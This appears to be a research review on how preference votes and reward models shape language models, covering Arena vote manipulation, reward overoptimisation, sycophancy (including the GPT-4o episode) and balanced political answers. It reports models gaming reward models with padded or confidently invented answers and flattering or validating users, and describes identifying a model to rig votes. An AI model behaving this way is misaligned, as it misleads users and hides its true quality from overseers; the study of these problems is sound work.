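These shifts are less alarming than they look because the data set was small, with an average of about 1,700 votes per model. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model. If one vote in ten is random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90, but the order stays much the same once there are enough votes. The simulated ranks jumped around as one would expect from chance: Llama 2 13B was 41st with 5% random votes and 34th with 10%. Careless voting of this kind should matter much less in Arena's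 current ranking, which has more than nine million votes.

Dishonest votes are worse because they all push in one direction. When Zhao and colleagues made 10% of the votes adversarial, all for the target model, Llama 2 13B climbed from 39th to 28th and Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th. A cheating developer would first have to recognise its own model behind the anonymous label. The researchers identified between 91% and 100% of the target's answers by checking whether each word was among those the model was likely to choose. In October 2024 they also sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and voted on the answers, despite its checks for bots. They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. In September 2025 Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

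Careless voters are hard to filter out by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, the students' agreement never exceeded 28 on any aspect of the answers, and was sometimes below zero. A platform that removed every unusual vote would lose many honest ones. The researchers argue that such disagreement is still informative, because it suggests that the two models are about equally good at the task.

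Surge AI, a competitor of Arena that sells human data labelling, judges the votes much more harshly. Its staff re-examined 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. In one case, the winning answer wrongly said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blames voters who skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive.

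The cake pan is a good example of a vote for a wrong answer, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or what counted as disagreement. A careful judge would disagree with about half of all votes cast by coin toss, so the figure implies that real voters did slightly worse than chance. Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, found good agreement between Arena's crowd and experts. Perhaps Surge AI picked unusually difficult or suspicious cases.

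The broader problem it raises is still serious, since people who skim probably don't vote at random. If they tend to choose the answer that looks more thorough, collecting more of their votes will make the measured preference for long answers more certain instead of cancelling it out.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

With a small KL penalty β, training can turn voters' slight preference for length into a strong tendency for the model to write longer responses. If 56% of voters prefer the longer of two versions that the starting model writes equally often, then with β at 0.1 a fully optimized model would write the longer one 92% of the time.

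Harder optimisation can also make the answers worse. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one it writes 49% of the time, a mediocre one it writes 49% of the time, and a padded but impressive-looking one it writes 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives each answer 0.6 times its quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for the padded answer's looks. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

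| KL penalty β | Share of padded answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

At first, training helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. The padded answer is so rare that its inflated reward has little effect. As β gets smaller, the model becomes more likely to write the answer with the highest reward, until it writes the padded answer nearly every time. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

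*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found this rise and fall in real language models. Having people judge the answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

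They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the small reward model's score went up while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

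Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues give length as one explanation for the fall. In ordinary answers, more text may nearly always mean more information, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then produces answers much longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. They say they saw this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

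Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but did not make the model better at any given distance. This result may depend on the training settings.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern for DPO as well as for RLHF and best-of-n, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that the damage comes from a reward model's errors about the best answers. Reversing the scores of the very best answers produced a model that looked fine after light optimisation and then collapsed. A reward model that ranked the best answers correctly was good enough for training even if it made mistakes about bad ones. This makes sense, because the model being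 trained soon stops producing bad answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of votes, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of votes, and the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm itself. Both grow very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain from a thousand votes would take a trillion votes. Tests with up to 300,000 votes on prompts from Arena fitted the predicted curve closely. The fit remained good when a third of the votes were reversed at random, which is more evidence that purely careless votes are a manageable problem.

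However, these experiments used a reward model as the final judge, so they show what happens when a small reward model imitates a larger one badly, but not when a reward model accurately imitates people who overrate long answers. In that case, the gold score would have the same bias and could keep rising while the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues point out this limitation, which also affects a common remedy: collecting fresh votes on the new model's answers and retraining the reward model. They estimate that splitting the optimisation into several such rounds delays the fall in the gold score, but the fresh votes would still come from people who overrate long answers.

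### Confident answers that are wrong

Voters who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how convincing it sounds, and training can exploit this. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models from three families against two reward models that were equally accurate overall and didn't check facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific details. In 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other gave high scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected factual questions 67% to 98% of the time.

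Developers often choose a reward model by how accurately it predicts preferences, but these two were equally accurate and still rewarded different things. The opposite habits also show that a finished model's bluffing need not come directly from the voters. Two stronger reward models served as judges, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not appear in their scores. The experiment shows that this training produces confident inventions, but it doesn't show how many voters would believe them, because no people judged the answers.

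Wang and colleagues also tested audits, which check some answers during training and deduct reward for faults. When the average penalty was the same, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. For instance, deducting 1 point from one bad answer in ten would work better than deducting 10 points from one in a hundred. Audits of randomly chosen answers worked as well, per audit, as targeted ones, so a developer could start checking facts without first knowing where its model is most likely to bluff.

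## How far preference data makes models flatter and agree

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained almost immediately that it praised everything they said. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction is known as sycophancy. OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

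*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users too much. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the good A/B results, and it relied on those results.

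By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided this was a mistake. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its launch rules so that problems with personality, honesty or reliability can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let volunteers try some models before release.

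### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A later, fuller account listed several changes in the update, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

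Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI concluded more firmly that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could check this by training the same model again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, but it has not published such a comparison.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The thumbs reward arrived with the April update, so it probably can't explain the sycophancy of the March version.

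Training on users' votes between two chatbot answers might make models flatter and agree more. A Wall Street Journal story, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on such votes, which ChatGPT prompted users for millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions with a lot of this training did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model. OpenAI kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

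All this is good circumstantial evidence that user feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

### Why raters might reward agreement

The standard explanation for sycophancy predates the GPT-4o episode. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by 27%.

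To test whether people vote for this behaviour, the researchers used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of votes by hired annotators. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. A regression on these labels predicted the annotator's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful answers also won votes.

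The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and used Claude 2's reward model to score two answers, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user. When the correction came without any explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, since the reward model may simply have given the fuller answer a higher score. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

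These errors were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows that convincing errors can fool raters, but not how often raters see errors this convincing.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work because the user liked it, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sharma and colleagues attribute its sycophancy only partly to human preference data, because the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

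### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes sycophancy worse. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake earns one reward and every correction earns another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

odds after = odds before × e^((reward for agreeing − reward for correcting) / β)

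Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time and 55% of voters prefer agreement, which makes the reward gap about 0.2. With β at 0.1 (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here), the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If 55% of voters prefer the correction instead, the same training cuts agreement to 5%. A small majority of voters can therefore make the model either flattering or fairly honest.

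Real corrections vary in quality, and one excellent correction can outweigh several mediocre ones. Suppose voters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. The agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes against each of nine mediocre corrections, but only 1% against an excellent one. It gets 54% of the votes overall. But the Bradley-Terry model converts the 1% result into a very large reward gap, so the corrections have a higher average reward than the agreeing answer. If the starting model writes all ten corrections equally often, training makes it agree less.

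Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

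Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also votes on the answers, because someone with a misconception may prefer an answer that shares it. Arena and ChatGPT both collect votes this way. The researchers did not test the idea, but a later study of three sets of votes is relevant to it.

### What three sets of votes reward

Users are often right, and a model should agree with them when they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta team (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore judged whether the user's claim was valid before judging the answer. They had an AI grader place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

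They applied it to votes from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment's annotators come from five countries and choose among four answers. The margin in the table is how often the winning answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
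| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This seems fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but it fits Arena less well. Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when the user had made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid. They also favoured it by a larger margin for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8). In HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

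Some of these groups may be small, since the researchers reported every group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the 23.4 is clearly above zero but may not really be higher than the 14.2 for valid factual claims.

The overall margins also understate the preference for agreeable answers because ties were so common. In 52% of Arena's comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, a large enough lean for training with a small β to turn into a strong habit. However, the margins don't control for other qualities, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was longer or better written. Training a model on these votes would have helped settle the matter, but the researchers only graded them.

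The contrast between Arena and Community Alignment fits Shapira's suspicion about people who vote on their own prompts. But the two datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and mix of claims, any of which could explain the contrast.

### Agreement from written rubrics and user profiles

Models can also learn to agree without any human votes. Many developers have an AI judge score answers against a written rubric, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rubrics for values that sound harmless. They deliberately chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. In the rubric for social harmony, it told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

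For each value, the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training ended. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a careless rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that most rubrics have this effect.

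Giving a chatbot information about its user had a larger effect. The team gave 14 commercial and open models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed directly by a message from that user. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. Every model became more sycophantic, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the rise. When a long conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.87 points.

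This supports OpenAI's remark that memory can make sycophancy worse. But the profiles were explicit and well placed, and a real chatbot's memory is patchier, so the usual effect on users is probably smaller.

### Agreement before preference training

If preference votes were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when a developer starts training on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All three models went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers before preference training with DPO or a similar method.

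The researchers used three tests, all scored as percentages. In the rebuttal test, a user disputes a correct answer to a maths or medical question, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views and ask which side the model supports. A neutral model would side with them 50% of the time. The advice test measures how often the model validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

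| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
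| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four were for OLMo 3. Its biggest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

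The 92% figure for Tülu 3 on the opinion test slightly understates the effect of preference training, because a neutral model would already score 50. Fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the model's excess above 50 after preference training. Even so, most of the sycophancy in these models was there before any preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated answers agreeing with a user from answers disagreeing. Strengthening this pattern made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly examples from each training dataset activated the pattern. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets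 for every model were fine-tuning data. These datasets tended to include subjective text about named people, with words such as "glad" and "pleased".

Counting examples is a rough way to measure their influence. DPO trains a model on the contrast between two answers, so a fairly small number of pairs could have a large effect if the chosen answers are usually more flattering. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers did score higher for sycophancy on average than the rejected ones, though this had little visible effect on the finished models.

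### Why GPT-4o could still have gone wrong

Yang and colleagues studied where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, while the GPT-4o episode was a sudden change between two versions of one model. What GPT-4o learned in pretraining was probably present in both versions, so it can't explain the difference users noticed within a day or two. Fine-tuning could have contributed, because OpenAI redoes its post-training for every update.

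OpenAI also used far more feedback, and in more ways. The open models learned from fixed sets of answer pairs, while GPT-4o had millions of comparisons a day from its own users, and then a reward based on their clicks. OpenAI used these users' preferences again when choosing among candidate models, and picking a popular one could have selected for flattery even if training had added none on average. The test on the open models included no such selection.

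Small open models may also inherit sycophancy from commercial models, which wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data and had already been trained on preferences. Some of the sycophancy that seems to come from fine-tuning could therefore have originated in the preference data used to train another company's model. Yang and colleagues found one public set of human preferences less sycophantic than the data from either training stage, but this doesn't show what a commercial model learned from its own users. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same training.

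Most likely, models learn to agree from ordinary text and example conversations, and preference training then strengthens or weakens the tendency, depending on which votes a developer uses and how heavily it weights them. The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is too sweeping when a company optimises as hard for its users' approval as OpenAI did.

### Repairs during training

One easy way to reduce sycophancy is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. This consistently led to less sycophantic choices when they used the reward model to select among several answers.

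Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In their simplest case, the penalty equals the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting, so both get the same reward and training leaves the rate of agreement where it started. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model in training may learn to fool with hints and selective framing. A penalty of this size also only stops sycophancy from growing, so if Yang and colleagues are right about where most of it comes from, a developer would need a larger penalty or better fine-tuning data to reduce it.

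Sycophancy is harder to fix in personal advice, because there is often no correct answer to check against. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models flatter users partly because they ignore everyone else involved. The method starts with a prompt about a conflict, such as a researcher who wants to use AI to write conference reviews. The model lists people the advice could affect and keeps the three most relevant, in this case the papers' authors, the organiser in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. It writes ten possible replies, some of them from these people's points of view. It then plays the user and each of the three people, and judges whether that person would veto each reply. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred ones in new preference pairs, and the model trains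 on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

The method worked well on four sets of prompts. When users said they intended to do something harmful, the endorsement rate fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general advice questions, the gap between the models' endorsement rate and that of human advisers shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 points. Another set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Of the posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the model excused 34.1%, down from 75.0%. Pairs created by an 8-billion-parameter model also made a 32-billion-parameter model less sycophantic, so a developer need not repeat the expensive simulation for every model.

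However, the trained model more often made a different mistake, condemning Reddit posters whom the forum had cleared. The endorsement rate counts only answers that clearly approve or criticise. After training, only 28% of the main test model's answers to general advice questions did so, so the rate leaves out most of them.

Training a model to stay neutral was a poor substitute. A user told one such model that he had cheated on his girlfriend, and it replied that his feelings were valid and that everyone goes through tough times. The model technically took no side, but a user could easily read the reply as approval.

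### Repairs by instruction, and what users wanted

A user or a company that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, adding a hint that the answer was yes or a hint that it was no. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times likelier a model is to answer "yes" after the "yes" hint than after the "no" hint. A score of 0 means the hint has no effect, and a score of 1 means "yes" is ten times likelier after the "yes" hint.

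Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some a little and made others worse. A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In the examples, the model considers how it would answer if the user had hinted the opposite, and how it would answer with no hint, before it responds. For users who sounded certain, the longer prompt cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, so a hint that had made a "yes" 25 times likelier now made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict such users, and the prompt made it do so more. The test allowed only one-word verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the prompt would reduce flattery in a long conversation.

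OpenAI says GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that outside researchers have since also found improvements. The non-profit lab Transluce, for instance, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

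OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chatted with it each day, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, though using it required paying at least $20 a month and finding it in a submenu. Company officials said internally that they had struggled to contain its potential for harm. One man who credited the model with talking him out of suicide called its removal "evil". At the time, 13 lawsuits over deaths and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users were going ahead in California.

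## Why balanced answers to contested questions win approval

A model can win votes by agreeing with raters only if it can guess their views. On a question such as whether abortion should be legal, an answer that pleases one rater may well annoy the next. A balanced answer, which sets out the main sides without choosing one, avoids this problem. It can win more votes than an answer that takes either side, even if most raters would prefer one that takes their own.

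### How a reward model handles disagreement

The Borda score, an answer's chance of winning a vote against a random rival, explains why balanced answers to contested questions win approval. Under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers to a prompt by this score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Halpern and colleagues trace its main step to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

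The proof is short. Training is finished when no small change to any reward would lower the loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, this happens when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score:

Borda score of A = average over rivals B of 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side increases with A's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

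You can also calculate the Borda score one rater at a time. Each rater gives an answer a score equal to the share of rival answers they like less, and the Borda score is the average over all raters. An answer that everybody ranks second out of three gets half a point from each. One that some people rank first and others rank last gets a full point from each person who ranks it first and nothing from the rest. The score therefore favours answers that few people dislike. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that bland answers can beat distinctive ones.

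Votes don't record how strongly people feel, so a mild majority preference can outweigh a minority's urgent need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, even though this information may decide whether the poorer users can afford college.

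### An example with three answers

Suppose a share q of raters favours a policy and the rest oppose it. They compare an answer for the policy, an answer against it and a balanced answer. In each camp, two thirds of raters rank their own side's answer first and the balanced answer second, and the other third reverse that order. Everyone ranks the opposing side's answer last.

The balanced answer gets a full point from a third of the raters and half a point from the rest, so its Borda score is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, whatever q is. The "for" answer averages 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 of a point from its own camp and gets nothing from the other, so it scores 5q/6. By the same reasoning, the "against" answer scores 5(1 − q)/6.

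| Share in favour (q) | "For" answer | Balanced answer | "Against" answer | Votes for "for" over balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 78% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 85% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 57% |

When 55% of raters are in favour, the balanced answer easily gets the highest Borda score, although only a third of raters rank it first. If raters could vote only for their favourite, the "for" answer would win with 37%. The majority's answer gets the highest Borda score only when more than 80% of raters are on its side.

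As with length and flattery, training with a small KL penalty β can turn this lead into a strong tendency to write the balanced answer. In the 55% case, a model that starts out writing all three answers equally often would write the balanced one more than 99% of the time after full training with β at 0.1.

The two-thirds figure is an assumption made for this example, and the result depends heavily on it. If a share t of each camp ranks its own side's answer first, the majority's answer wins once the majority camp's share of raters passes (2 − t)/(1 + t). When t is 90%, that threshold is 58%. If all raters put their own side first, any majority is enough. If at least half of each camp prefers the balanced answer, no majority can beat it. So balanced answers win votes when a fair number of people on each side choose them over answers they agree with.

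### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited votes on every pair of answers from a fixed list, and that training can set each answer's reward freely. It also assumes that the raters for every pair are a random sample of one population and vote honestly for the answer they prefer. None of these assumptions is quite true in practice, though it matters more where some fail than where others do.

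A real reward model computes all its rewards with one set of parameters, so changing the reward for one answer changes the rewards for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every rater agrees on which is better. The model finds the best overall fit to the votes, and it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit the others better.

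The winner also depends on which answers are compared. At 78% support, the "for" answer beats each of the others head-to-head, but the balanced answer still has the higher Borda score because it wins 85% of votes against the unpopular "against" answer, while the "for" answer wins 78%. If the "against" answer is removed, the "for" answer wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a known weakness of Borda scoring. It also points out that a language model's possible answers don't form a fixed list, and that the model changes while developers collect the votes.

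Near-copies cause a similar problem, because ten paraphrases of one argument count as ten rivals. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone then has to decide what counts as close. None of this would matter at 55% support, because the balanced answer does better than the "for" answer against every possible rival.

Many developers also collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, regardless of the margin. In the example, the majority's answer then takes over at 75% support instead of 80%.

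Raters could gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose 70% favour the policy, and the supporters who rank the "for" answer first choose the "against" answer over the balanced one. The balanced answer's score falls from 0.67 to 0.43, and the "for" answer wins with 0.58. At 55% support, the same tactic makes the "against" answer win. Most raters probably don't vote this strategically, and it would take a lot of them to change the result.

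Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the votes preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A model that estimated ranges and judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so on 13%. It was slightly less accurate at predicting which answers people found helpful (66% compared with 68%). On political questions, judging by the bottom of the range would presumably favour balanced answers even more, because fewer raters strongly dislike them.

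### What 7,434 Americans approved of

The example assumes that people on both sides find a balanced answer acceptable. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings by 7,434 people in the US.

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to angry. Five models answered all 200 questions with little instruction beyond a suggested length of 150 words. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side, then combined the two into a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing one on the trade-offs. The researchers removed bold text and other formatting from all 1,600 answers so that it wouldn't affect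 the ratings.

Each participant gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair". The main results are for agreement with "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval, meaning that both sides approve of it equally and no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The second condition, which defines the Pareto frontier, is needed because an answer that everybody hates also gets equal approval. In practice, the researchers could compare only the eight kinds of answer they had tested, so they picked the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

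| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

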